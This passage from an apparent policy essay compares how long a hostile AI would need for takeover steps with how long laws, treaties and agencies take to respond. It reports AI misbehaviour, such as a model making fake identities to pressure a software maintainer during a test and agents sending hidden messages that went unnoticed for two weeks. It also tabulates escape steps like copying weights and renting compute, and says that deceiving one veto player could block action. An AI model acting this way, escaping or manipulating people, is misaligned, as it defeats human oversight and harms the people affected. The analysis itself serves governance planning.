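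Biology is full of such waits. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Instant design would have saved two days out of 11 months. An attacker making a biological weapon would not wait for regulators but would still have to wait for cells to grow.

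More thought can sometimes replace an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments instead of sitting idle. This made its use of chip time about 1.38 times as efficient, although the confidence interval includes the possibility of no gain, and raised total cost by 53%. They also asked models to predict how experiments would turn out, because a system that already knows a test's result can skip it. The models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. These were cheap tests of software, though, and the saving may not carry over to chemistry or engineering, where models have far fewer results to learn from.

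Manufacturing is slower. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Even in a finished factory, processing a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average, and up to 20 for advanced designs, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. A cargo plane can then carry the chips across the Pacific in a day, but heavy equipment may need two or three weeks by ship.

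Getting energy can take even longer. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a grid connection to commercial operation. But part of the delay is administrative, and a determined builder can avoid some of it. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, using an existing factory building and gas turbines to supplement the grid. xAI still relied on chips and turbines that other companies had already made.

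An AI that used existing hardware would avoid most of these delays. Someone with a working payment account can rent computers in minutes. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits a second, and a little over two hours at one gigabit. Finding enough suitable chips to run the copy is harder, since most are in data centres whose owners keep them busy and monitor the bills. Even OpenAI lists computing power as a limit on its research, and expects that this limit may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

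Persuading people to cooperate can take as little as a phone call or as long as a career. Help Net Security describes criminals who impersonate employees and persuade help-desk staff to reset passwords. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, though the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. An AI has to wait for people to respond, but it could approach thousands of them at once and might need only a few to agree.

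Larger projects would take an AI longer if it needed a planning permit, a bank loan or a change in the law, because it would have to wait for the same slow institutions that are supposed to put humans at a disadvantage. It could avoid them by acting illegally, but something as large as a power station is hard to build in secret.

### A ladder of durations

The table below arranges these steps from fast to slow. The last step is building an industrial base that could run without people, which would need mines, power stations, chip factories and robots to maintain them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. If robot-run industry began at a thousandth of the size of today's industry, it would take ten years to reach today's size by doubling every year, or two and a half years by doubling every three months. Nobody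 has observed either rate, so how long this step would take is a guess.

| Step | Plausible duration | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Move from one machine in a network to another | 27 seconds at the fastest, 29 minutes on average | Measured by CrowdStrike in human-led attacks |
| Spread a worm to most vulnerable machines | 10 minutes | Measured for Slammer in 2003 |
| Copy a one-terabyte model to another data centre | 13 minutes to 2 hours | Calculated from connection speed |
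| Recruit a few human helpers | Hours to weeks | Conjectured |
| Ship heavy equipment across the Pacific | 2 to 3 weeks | Typical of present shipping |
| Process advanced chips in an existing factory | 3 to 5 months | Industry estimate |
| Set up a large data centre with chips already made | 4 months | Measured once, at a record pace |
| Build a chip factory | About 2 years | Measured average, 1990 to 2020 |
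| Build an independent industrial base | 2½ to 10 years or more | Conjectured |

Some steps can run at the same time, and an AI that could use existing data centres and human workers might not need the slowest ones until later, if at all, so adding up the rows would not give the length of a takeover. Slow steps give defenders extra time only if someone notices them. A two-year delay to build a chip factory, for example, offers little protection if everyone believes the factory belongs to an ordinary company.

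## How long laws, treaties and agencies take

Institutional response time, the quantity in premise 2, varies widely. The British Parliament has passed a law in a day, while a nuclear test ban treaty that diplomats finished negotiating in 1996 is still not in force. How long a response takes depends on whether people follow ordinary or emergency procedures, and on how much work they did beforehand.

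### Ordinary laws in Europe

In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must then agree on a text. If they agree in the first round, the law passes "at first reading". The European Parliamentary Research Service calculated that such laws took an average of 17 months in the 2019–2024 term, while laws needing a second reading took 39. According to its *Adoption of OLP acts*, 86% passed at first reading, which puts the overall average at about 20 months.

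The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also passed at first reading but took much longer. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* begins in October 2020, when national leaders asked the Commission to define high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The governments settled their position in December 2022 and Parliament did so in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Votes, signatures and publication took most of the next eight months, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

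Companies had no new duties on that day, because the Act's rules apply in stages. Bans on a few practices began in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, followed in August 2025. Most other provisions took effect in August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff, were due to begin then too, but companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would show them how to comply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first one in October 2026.

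The EU had to pass a second law to postpone part of its AI Act. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. They now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices. The later date is seven years and three months after the Act was proposed. The postponement took eight months, although EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release, describes the new dates as a matter of "utmost priority". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains that the EU only gave itself more time.

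The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the governments settled their position, and the negotiators wrote such a chapter over the following year. Lawmakers can therefore respond to a large surprise during a long procedure, as long as the text can still be changed.

Negotiators settled the substance of the EU AI Act in December 2023. When its rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the information behind them was about 20 months old (*L* in the earlier model). In September 2024, nine months after the agreement (*D*), OpenAI released its first model that uses extra computing power when it runs. Thresholds based on training can miss this kind of progress.

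### American statutes and rules

Major American laws often take one or two years to pass, if they pass at all. The Obama administration published its plan for financial reform in June 2009, and the president signed the resulting Dodd-Frank Act 13 months later. Members of Congress introduced a bill to subsidise chip factories in June 2020, and the funding became law in August 2022. The Commerce Department completed its first award in September 2024.

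Many statutes leave the details to an agency, which then has to write rules. It normally publishes a draft, takes public comments for a month or two, answers them and issues a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later. Although these fixed periods add up to only a few months, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. Agencies spend most of that time gathering evidence, estimating costs and making the rule strong enough to survive a lawsuit.

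Workplace safety rules took even longer, averaging more than seven years between 1981 and 2010. The US Labor Department knew silica dust was dangerous by the 1930s, when it made a film about it. OSHA, the department's safety agency, put a stricter limit on its agenda in 1997, took until 2016 to decide on the rule and issue it, and began enforcing it on building sites in 2017.

### Treaties

After governments negotiate and sign a treaty, each must usually have it approved at home, a step called ratification. The treaty enters into force once enough of them have ratified it. Arms-control treaties are the nearest precedent for an international agreement on dangerous AI, and the time they take varies enormously.

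| Treaty | Negotiation | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 10 days of final talks | 2 months |
| New START (2010) | 11 months | 10 months |
| START I (1991) | 9 years | 3 years 4 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 2 years 8 months | Not in force after 30 years |

New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, is a reasonable example of a fast treaty. The two governments had decades of practice and an earlier treaty to work from. Even so, they took seven years after New START entered into force to finish the reductions, in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).

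START I is closer to a typical case for a complicated treaty. The talks broke down for more than a year in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union collapsed five months after the signing, leaving its weapons in four countries. Its successor, START II, never entered into force. The comprehensive test ban was negotiated fairly quickly, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The more approvals a treaty needs, the more chances it has to stall.

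American, British and Soviet diplomats agreed on a test ban in ten days in Moscow in 1963, but they had been arguing about one since 1958 and arrived knowing which issues they could settle and which to leave out. The Cuban missile crisis, nine months earlier, had also given their leaders a reason to hurry. Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts for *Evolution of Treaties* and found that most arms-control treaties are decades in the making, with officials working out definitions and inspection methods long before the politics allow an agreement. A government that wanted a fast treaty on AI would have to do this preparatory work first, without knowing whether an agreement would ever become politically possible.

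### Laws made in an emergency

The Coronavirus Act 2020 gave British ministers many temporary powers, such as registering retired nurses and postponing elections. The House of Lords Library records that ministers introduced the bill on 19 March, the Commons passed it on 23 March and the Lords passed it on 25 March. It became law the same day.

Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in four sitting days, mainly by cutting the gaps between stages, which normally give members and outsiders time to read a bill and suggest changes. For a long bill, these gaps usually add up to about ten weeks across the two houses, according to the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*.

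A health minister said that drafting the bill had already taken three and a half weeks of intense work, even though officials could borrow from a pandemic flu bill they had prepared after a 2016 exercise. Britain had confirmed its first cases on 31 January, nearly eight weeks before the Act passed. Ministers imposed the lockdown itself under a 1984 public health law.

In *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020), the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee accepted that detailed scrutiny of the fast-tracked Coronavirus Bill had been impractical in March. But the MPs thought ministers might have used an emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, as a stop-gap while Parliament examined the bill properly. The government replied that this would have been open to legal challenge. The MPs also found the safeguards in the Coronavirus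 Act weaker than those in the 2004 law. The Commons could vote every six months to end the temporary powers, but it had to end all of them or none.

Haste had also caused confusion about what the law was. On 30 July 2020 the health secretary announced that, from midnight, people in parts of northern England would be banned from meeting other households indoors. The ban had no legal force until 5 August.

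British governments can move faster than they did in March 2020. Parliament took the law implementing the EU trade agreement through every stage in one day, 30 December 2020. After the Omagh bombing in August 1998, Parliament did not meet for 18 days, but it passed a counter-terrorism law within two days of returning. The Lords Constitution Committee warned in 2009 that fast-tracking encourages "knee-jerk" laws and lets ministers slip in non-urgent matters. It recommended that such laws normally expire after a set time unless Parliament renews them.

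The US Congress authorised military force on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, and President Bush signed the measure on 18 September. Its main clause is a single sentence with no end date, and later presidents used it against groups that did not exist in 2001.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved its own version, but House leaders replaced it overnight with a different text. The final bill was introduced on 23 October, and both chambers had passed it by 25 October. Some members complained that they had no time to read it. Congress set several of the new powers to expire at the end of 2005, but later made most of them permanent. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had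 repeatedly misused its expanded power to demand customer records without a judge's approval.

Congress was slower in the 2008 financial crisis, even though the whole banking system was at risk. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend up to $700 billion on bad mortgage assets. The House voted it down on 29 September, and American share prices fell by at least 7% that day. Congress passed a longer version on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman failed.

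The Treasury then changed its plan for the money and bought shares in banks, making the first payments on 28 October. It could do this without going back to Congress because the law was broad. In February 2009, a panel Congress had set up to oversee the spending reported that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for assets worth about $176 billion.

Legislatures can act within days or weeks when almost everyone agrees that something terrible is happening. In all these emergencies the public could see the damage, whether a burning building, a full hospital or a failed bank. If an AI concealed what it was doing, legislators would have no such reason to skip the usual stages. They also acted quickly partly by leaving the hard choices for later, which is why these laws gave the executive so much power.

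### Where agencies lose time

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the delay in regulating robots into the time until officials can see a change, the time until they respond and the time until help reaches the people affected. For a hostile AI, the corresponding delays are in noticing the threat, deciding what to do and carrying it out. Liu counts a response as begun only when officials have changed an enforceable obligation, opened a formal review or delivered money or other material help, so a public statement is not enough.

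Even a company that runs AI systems can take a long time to notice what they are doing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes an incident at OpenAI that became public in July 2026. More than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Sanders cites the incident in support of a ban, but the delay matters most here, because a government agency that relied on the company's own reports would have found out even later.

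The White House Accord of September 2026 is a recent example of how long it takes to make a decision and carry it out. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed this set of voluntary safety promises on 29 September. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted a charter by the middle of the month (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

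The task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines for the promises on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. Further deadlines, for control standards and reviews by company boards, fall in January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The first deadline comes 93 days after the signing, when an average EU law would still have more than a year to go.

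But hiring an auditor is only the first step in carrying out the Accord. The auditor must then inspect the models and report, and someone must act on the report. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty. By Liu's test, the Accord would not count as a response because it creates no enforceable obligation. That may be too strict if the companies do what they promised. The Accord was quick because it was voluntary, so nobody needed to pass a statute or answer public comments.

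Outsiders sometimes cannot tell how long an agency is taking. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. More than three months later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Officials may have used the framework throughout those months or hardly at all.

The remedy depends on which delay is longest. A faster vote would not have shortened the two weeks OpenAI took to notice the problem, and better monitoring would not have sped up Europe's technical standards.

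### Two proposals in December 2026

On 23 November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he was speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

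A year would be very fast for a binding treaty. New START had only two parties and still took 21 months from the first talks to entry into force. The UN has also moved slowly on AI. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* notes that Guterres first asked the General Assembly for AI rules in 2017. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI that can only advise, and the UN took until the following February to appoint its 40 members. Countries could meet the new deadline with a non-binding declaration, which would be much easier to agree on but also to ignore. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

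In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow a government. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place, and people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that the bill went to a Senate committee that month and has not moved since. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, after the Democrats' victory in both chambers.

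The agency would need time to start work even after a favourable vote. When Congress last created a cabinet department, the Department of Homeland Security, it acted under the pressure of the 2001 attacks and mostly combined existing agencies. The department still did not take them over until March 2003, nearly 18 months after the attacks. Sanders's pause would cover the wait for the new agency, but only once the bill had become law.

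### What average durations leave out

The European averages cover only completed laws. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for harm caused by AI in September 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The averages exclude that time because the directive never became law. In the 2021–2022 US Congress, members introduced about 15,000 bills, and 362 became public laws, or roughly one in 40. This ratio overstates how often proposals fail, because many bills duplicate one another and others pass as part of larger bills. Even so, estimating when a proposal will become law also requires estimating how likely it is to pass.

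The chance that a proposal has become law by a given time is the share of proposals that ever pass, multiplied by the share of those that pass within that time. If half of all proposals eventually pass, and half of those pass within 17 months, a proposal has a one in four chance of becoming law within 17 months.

Lists of emergency laws have the same fault, and Congress looks quick after disasters partly because people remember the disasters that led to laws. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, the Senate rejected wider background checks for gun buyers within about four months. Congress did not pass a major gun law until June 2022. The whole country knew about the shooting, but legislators disagreed about the remedy. They might well disagree about shutting down AI systems that businesses and hospitals relied on.

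A second fault is that the 17 months include waiting as well as work, which makes institutions look slower than they need to be. EU negotiators settle most laws in meetings called trilogues. They held 973 of them in the 2019–2024 term, a little over three for each completed law that involved any. For the AI Act, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* lists trilogues in only five months of 2023. Officials prepare between meetings, but a draft also spends long periods waiting for a committee, a translation or the end of a holiday. Parliament and the governments can remove much of this waiting when they choose to. They completed 118 laws without any trilogue in the 2019–2024 term, up from 28 in the previous one, partly because they used their urgent procedure more often.

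Some of the delay in passing laws is useful because it gives people outside government time to find mistakes. Much of the rest occurs because legislators are busy with other bills. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in four sitting days by putting other business aside, which is far easier to do for one emergency than for ten at once. A hostile AI that caused several unrelated crises in the same month might therefore slow down even a legislature that had previously acted within a week.

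## How veto rights and unanimity rules add delay

A response also takes longer when more people have the power to block it. Boris Johnson's government could pass the Coronavirus Act in four sitting days partly because it had a large majority in the Commons and the Lords could only delay the bill. The comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996 cannot take effect without the consent of 44 named countries, and after 30 years several still withhold it.

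### Why more vetoes leave fewer options

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a *veto player* as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Some veto players are institutional, meaning the constitution gives them their power. A new American law needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president's veto. Other veto players are partisan, such as a party in a coalition government, which may have no legal veto but can stop a bill if the coalition needs its votes.

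Each veto player accepts only policies it prefers to the present one. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that can defeat the present policy its "winset". When every player has a veto, the winset contains only the policies they all prefer, and when it is small, little can change.

Suppose the law makes AI companies test a new model for 10 days before release. One coalition party would like 30 days, a second would like 50, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. The first party will accept anything between 10 and 50 days, and the second anything between 10 and 90, so they can agree on any period between 10 and 50. If a third party that wants 20 days joins the coalition, it will accept nothing above 30, and the range shrinks to 10 to 30 days. If the third party instead wants five days, it rejects every increase, the other two reject every reduction, and the law stays as it is.

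A third party that wants 40 days makes no difference, because it will accept anything the first party accepts. In Tsebelis's terms, the other two "absorb" it. On a single issue, then, the distance between the two most extreme players matters more than the number of players. When a law covers two issues, the ranges become overlapping circles, but the reasoning is the same.

The filibuster can give the minority party in the US Senate a veto that is easy to miss. A simple majority can pass a bill, but ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 senators, so most important bills need votes from both parties. Tsebelis uses this to explain David Mayhew's puzzling finding that Congress passed about as many significant laws when the two parties shared power as when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers.

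Tsebelis's best example of removing vetoes is the Single European Act of 1987. Until then, ministers normally decided by unanimity, so every government had a veto. The Act introduced majority voting on many subjects, and ministers then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within about five years. The voting rule wasn't the only cause, though, since the governments had given up their vetoes because they already wanted a single market.

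### From blocking to delaying

Tsebelis's theory predicts whether policy can change, not how long the change takes. Jochem (2003), in *Veto Players or Veto Points?*, points out that Tsebelis assumes bargaining takes no time or effort, so veto players would immediately find an acceptable policy or give up if there was none. Vetoes cause delay only if veto players need time to learn what the others will accept and to trade concessions.

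That is plausible, but disagreement could also make laws appear to pass faster on average. If politicians never introduce bills that a coalition partner would block, the bills they do introduce may pass quickly.

The power to delay can sometimes have the same effect as a veto. In a book with Jeannette Money, Tsebelis described cases in which the House of Lords, which cannot permanently block most bills, delayed one until an election, after which it was dropped. A government short of time may therefore make concessions to a body it could eventually overrule. During an attack by a hostile AI, almost anyone who could delay the response would have this kind of bargaining power.

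### A calculation with 27 members

The EU has 27 members, and all of them must agree on some subjects, including taxation and most of foreign policy. If each of *n* members accepts a text with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all accept is

*p*ⁿ.

If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all accept is about 25% with 27 members and 86% with three. For 27 members to have an even chance of agreeing, each would need about a 97.5% chance of accepting.

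A second calculation concerns time, and assumes that everyone accepts in the end. Suppose each member takes one month on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution. This means that a member who has not yet answered is just as likely to answer tomorrow as on any earlier day. If the members decide in turn, the last consent arrives after 27 months on average. If they all decide at once, the average is

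1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/27 months,

or about 3.9 months. With 27 members still deciding, the first answer takes only 1/27 of a month on average. The next takes 1/26 of a month, and so on, until a single member remains and takes a full month. About a quarter of the total wait is therefore for one member.

The table shows what happens if the 27 decide at once but fewer of them have to agree.

| Consents needed | Average wait, if everyone eventually accepts | Chance of enough consents, if each accepts with probability 0.95 |
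|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 3.9 months | 25% |
| Any 26 | 2.9 months | 61% |
| Any 25 | 2.4 months | 85% |
| Any 15 | 0.8 months | Over 99.9% |

Refusals can also multiply the time spent waiting. Suppose negotiators wait for every answer, redraft the text if anyone refuses, and have the same 25% chance of unanimous approval with each new version. They will need four rounds on average, or about 16 months at 3.9 months a round. A group of three members would need about two months.

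Unlike the governments in this model, real ones consult each other and follow their allies, so their decisions are not independent. If all 27 always gave the same answer, the chance of unanimous acceptance would be 95% instead of 25%. Some also take longer than others, and some never accept. If one parliament takes a year on average, the whole group will take at least that long on average.

Members can also gain by holding out. The last government to agree can ask for large concessions, so others may delay in the hope of being last. Jochem cites research on a German tax reform in which the liberal party blocked a compromise with the opposition mainly to improve its standing with voters. Negotiators can usually win over a reluctant member by changing the text, but that takes time and often weakens the measure.

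### What studies of legislation have found

*Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1999) tested veto player theory on laws about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments passed fewer significant laws when their parties were further apart ideologically. But the sample contained only 75 such laws, and when each type of government was analyzed separately, the result was statistically significant only for "minimal winning" coalitions, which lose their majority if any party leaves.

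*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test on a much larger scale, using more than 1,000 reports on 13 countries to record about 5,600 social and economic reforms over 20 years. Ideological distance between governing parties had no clear effect across all governments. In minimal winning coalitions, however, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties agreed to 14 when they were furthest apart. This pattern makes sense because a coalition with votes to spare can ignore one of its parties, and a minority government depends on opposition parties that the researchers did not count as veto players.

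Unlike those two studies, *Veto Players and Welfare State Change* (Däubler, 2008) measured how long reforms took. It followed 341 bills on pensions, family benefits and similar entitlements through the parliaments of Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom. Bills introduced by members of the governing parties, rather than by the cabinet, took longer and were less likely to pass when the government contained more parties or the parties were further apart. A second chamber clearly delayed them only when the opposition controlled it and its approval was required.

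None of this affected bills from the cabinet, 96% of which passed. Däubler thinks that cabinets settle their disagreements before they introduce a bill. If so, much of the delay happened before he started measuring. In an emergency that nobody had planned for, ministers would have to do this bargaining during the time they had to respond. An earlier study found no delay from veto players, which Däubler attributes to its treating both kinds of bill alike.

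The largest study, König's *Divergence or convergence?* (2007), analysed more than 9,000 proposals that the European Commission made between 1984 and 1999. König estimated each government's position from its parties' election manifestos, which are a rough guide to what a government wants from a particular EU law. In farming, trade and the internal market, decisions took longer when governments were further apart. Majority voting made decisions faster, while involving the European Parliament made them somewhat slower. The median time rose from about 100 days in the 1980s to about 140 in the early 1990s. These figures are far below the recent average of 17 months for laws passed at first reading, because König included many farm and trade measures in which Parliament had no part.

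Golub (2007) studied the most important types of EU law with a different statistical model. He also found that majority voting speeds up decisions and that extreme differences between governments slow them down. Surprisingly, he found that decisions became faster as the EU gained members. Toshkov (2017) concluded that the eastern enlargement, which brought in ten countries in 2004, had little effect on speed, and that its effect is very hard to separate from the effects of other changes at the time.

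Adding members may cause little delay if a majority can outvote them or if their preferences fall between those of the existing members. That would fit Tsebelis's theory, but it is a convenient explanation unless someone measures the new members' positions first.

Other evidence also weighs against relying on the number of vetoes alone. Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* notes that a second chamber can propose laws as well as block them. Of the four American states that have switched between one chamber and two, three passed more laws on average when they had two, and Nebraska passed more with one. Four states over 150 years are very thin evidence, as the article acknowledges. Freier (2022), in *The Political Economy of Germany’s ‘Agenda 2010’ Reforms*, discusses a major overhaul of German welfare and employment law that passed despite many veto players. The overhaul split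 the chancellor's own party, and Däubler writes that the early election of 2005 was called largely because majorities were becoming harder to find.

### Treaties that governments sign and don't ratify

Treaties have two sets of veto players, the governments that negotiate them and the legislatures or voters who must approve them. In 2004, for example, 25 governments agreed on a constitution for the EU. König and Finke (2007) describe it as a modest reform that kept about as many of the old provisions as it changed, but French and Dutch voters rejected it. Its replacement, the Lisbon Treaty, entered into force at the end of 2009.

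The *ratification gap* is the difference between the countries that have signed a treaty and those that have ratified it. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used a database of 128 arms-control agreements at Uppsala University to test whether the gap was related to the number of ways of checking compliance, to procedures for handling violations and disputes, or to whether a treaty had two parties or many. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap, and treaties with more ways of checking compliance even had a slightly smaller one.

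This is weak evidence that design does not matter, because a few treaties account for most of the gap and make any pattern hard to detect. Governments that dislike inspections can also weaken a treaty during negotiations or refuse to sign it, and the gap doesn't reflect either.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect domestic politics instead, although they base this on earlier research and individual cases rather than their own data. In the United States, a third of the senators plus one can block a treaty. The longer a treaty waits, the more likely a new government is to take office and lose interest. President Trump announced in 2019 that the United States would withdraw its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had never ratified.

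The ratification gap measures how many signatories have not ratified a treaty, not how long the treaty took to enter into force. About 27% of the signatories in the database never ratified the Outer Space Treaty, but it entered into force in 1967, within nine months of opening for signature. The rule for entry into force matters more for speed, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues did not test it. The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any 50 countries and entered into force in about 19 months, whereas the test ban treaty needs ratification by all 44 countries it names.

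Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each country takes a year on average to ratify and that all of them work at the same time. A treaty that needed any 50 of its 150 signatories to ratify would reach that number after about five months. A treaty that needed 44 particular countries would take almost four and a half years, even if none of them refused.

The test ban also shows the limits of getting around a veto. Diplomats negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which can act only if no member objects. India objected in 1996. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, and it passed by 158 votes to three. But India was also one of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, so it could still block the treaty by not ratifying it. The Conference has not produced a treaty since.

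Andersson Sundén and colleagues see the same pattern in promises about AI. They cite an assessment that found companies had carried out an average of 53% of their voluntary commitments to the White House. They also point out that strict rules may be harder to apply to AI than to weapons, because companies, unlike armies, can move to a more lenient country.

### Emergencies, mistakes and lasting promises

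A shared emergency can make agreement easier even when each party has a veto, and the theory allows for this. If the party that wanted five days of testing is frightened by an accident and now wants 20, a coalition that could agree on nothing can agree on anything between 10 and 30 days. Angelova and colleagues found that governments introduced about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank. That effect is fairly modest, and a recession is much easier to recognise than a hidden AI system.

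Governments can agree that an emergency requires action and still disagree about what to do. In May 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, the European Commission proposed that the EU borrow €750 billion for economic recovery. National leaders agreed unanimously after eight weeks. In November, Hungary and Poland blocked the plan because they objected to a separate rule that would let the EU withhold money from countries that undermined the rule of law. The leaders reached a compromise in December, and the last countries ratified the borrowing at the end of May 2021, a year after the proposal.

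A better defence of vetoes is that they stop bad decisions. Suppose an official approves a necessary emergency order 90% of the time and a harmful one 20% of the time. If three such officials judge independently and all must agree, a harmful order gets through less than 1% of the time, but a necessary one gets through only 73% of the time. If any two of the three are enough, a harmful order gets through about 10% of the time and a necessary one about 97%, which is better than a single official on both counts.

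These benefits mostly disappear if the officials rely on the same information. A hostile AI that could forge one convincing report might deceive all three. Unanimity also makes it easier for an AI to prevent action, since it would need to deceive, bribe or threaten only one veto player. But it would have to win over all of them to get a harmful law passed.

A veto is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Accounts differ on whether Arkhipov's consent was formally required. Requiring several people to agree makes much less sense for an order to disconnect a data centre for an hour, unless hospitals or power stations depend on that data centre.

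Vetoes also make a government's commitments harder to reverse. Tsebelis notes that many economists value a government's ability to commit itself to rules it cannot easily change later. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided the Senate's veto because it was a political agreement instead of a treaty. That made the agreement possible, but it also made it easy for President Trump to abandon it in 2018. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI needed nobody else's consent, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office in 2025.

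The same stability also keeps outdated rules in place. Requiring every party to agree to amendments would help preserve a treaty that set the right limits on AI, but it would make the treaty dangerously slow to fix if developers found a way around those limits.

### Faster rules and what they cost

The least disruptive way to save time is for all members to decide at the same time. In the calculation with 27 members, this cuts the average wait from 27 months to 3.9 without taking away anyone's veto. The main obstacle is that governments often prefer to see what others do before committing. Another option is an agreement among only the few countries that have most of the world's AI chips. This would need fewer consents, but an AI could then try to operate from a country outside the agreement.

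Majority voting saves more time, but the outvoted countries may not cooperate. In September 2015 the European Commission proposed moving 120,000 asylum seekers from overcrowded countries to other members. Ministers approved the plan 13 days later, outvoting the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary never accepted anyone under the plan. The EU's highest court upheld the plan in September 2017 but did not find until April 2020 that Hungary had broken EU law by not complying. Response time includes carrying out a decision, so a quick vote achieves little if the outvoted countries control the people or resources needed to do so. For example, a majority could order every member to shut down certain data centres, but it would still rely on the police and engineers of the countries that voted against.

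Counting silence as consent removes the delay caused by inattention. In the calculation, about ten of the 27 members would not have answered after one month, and under a one-month deadline they would all count as agreeing. Other voting rules give an absence the same effect as a vote against. For example, certain amendments in the European Parliament need a majority of all its members. Tsebelis calculates that if a third of the members are away, such an amendment needs the votes of three-quarters of those present.

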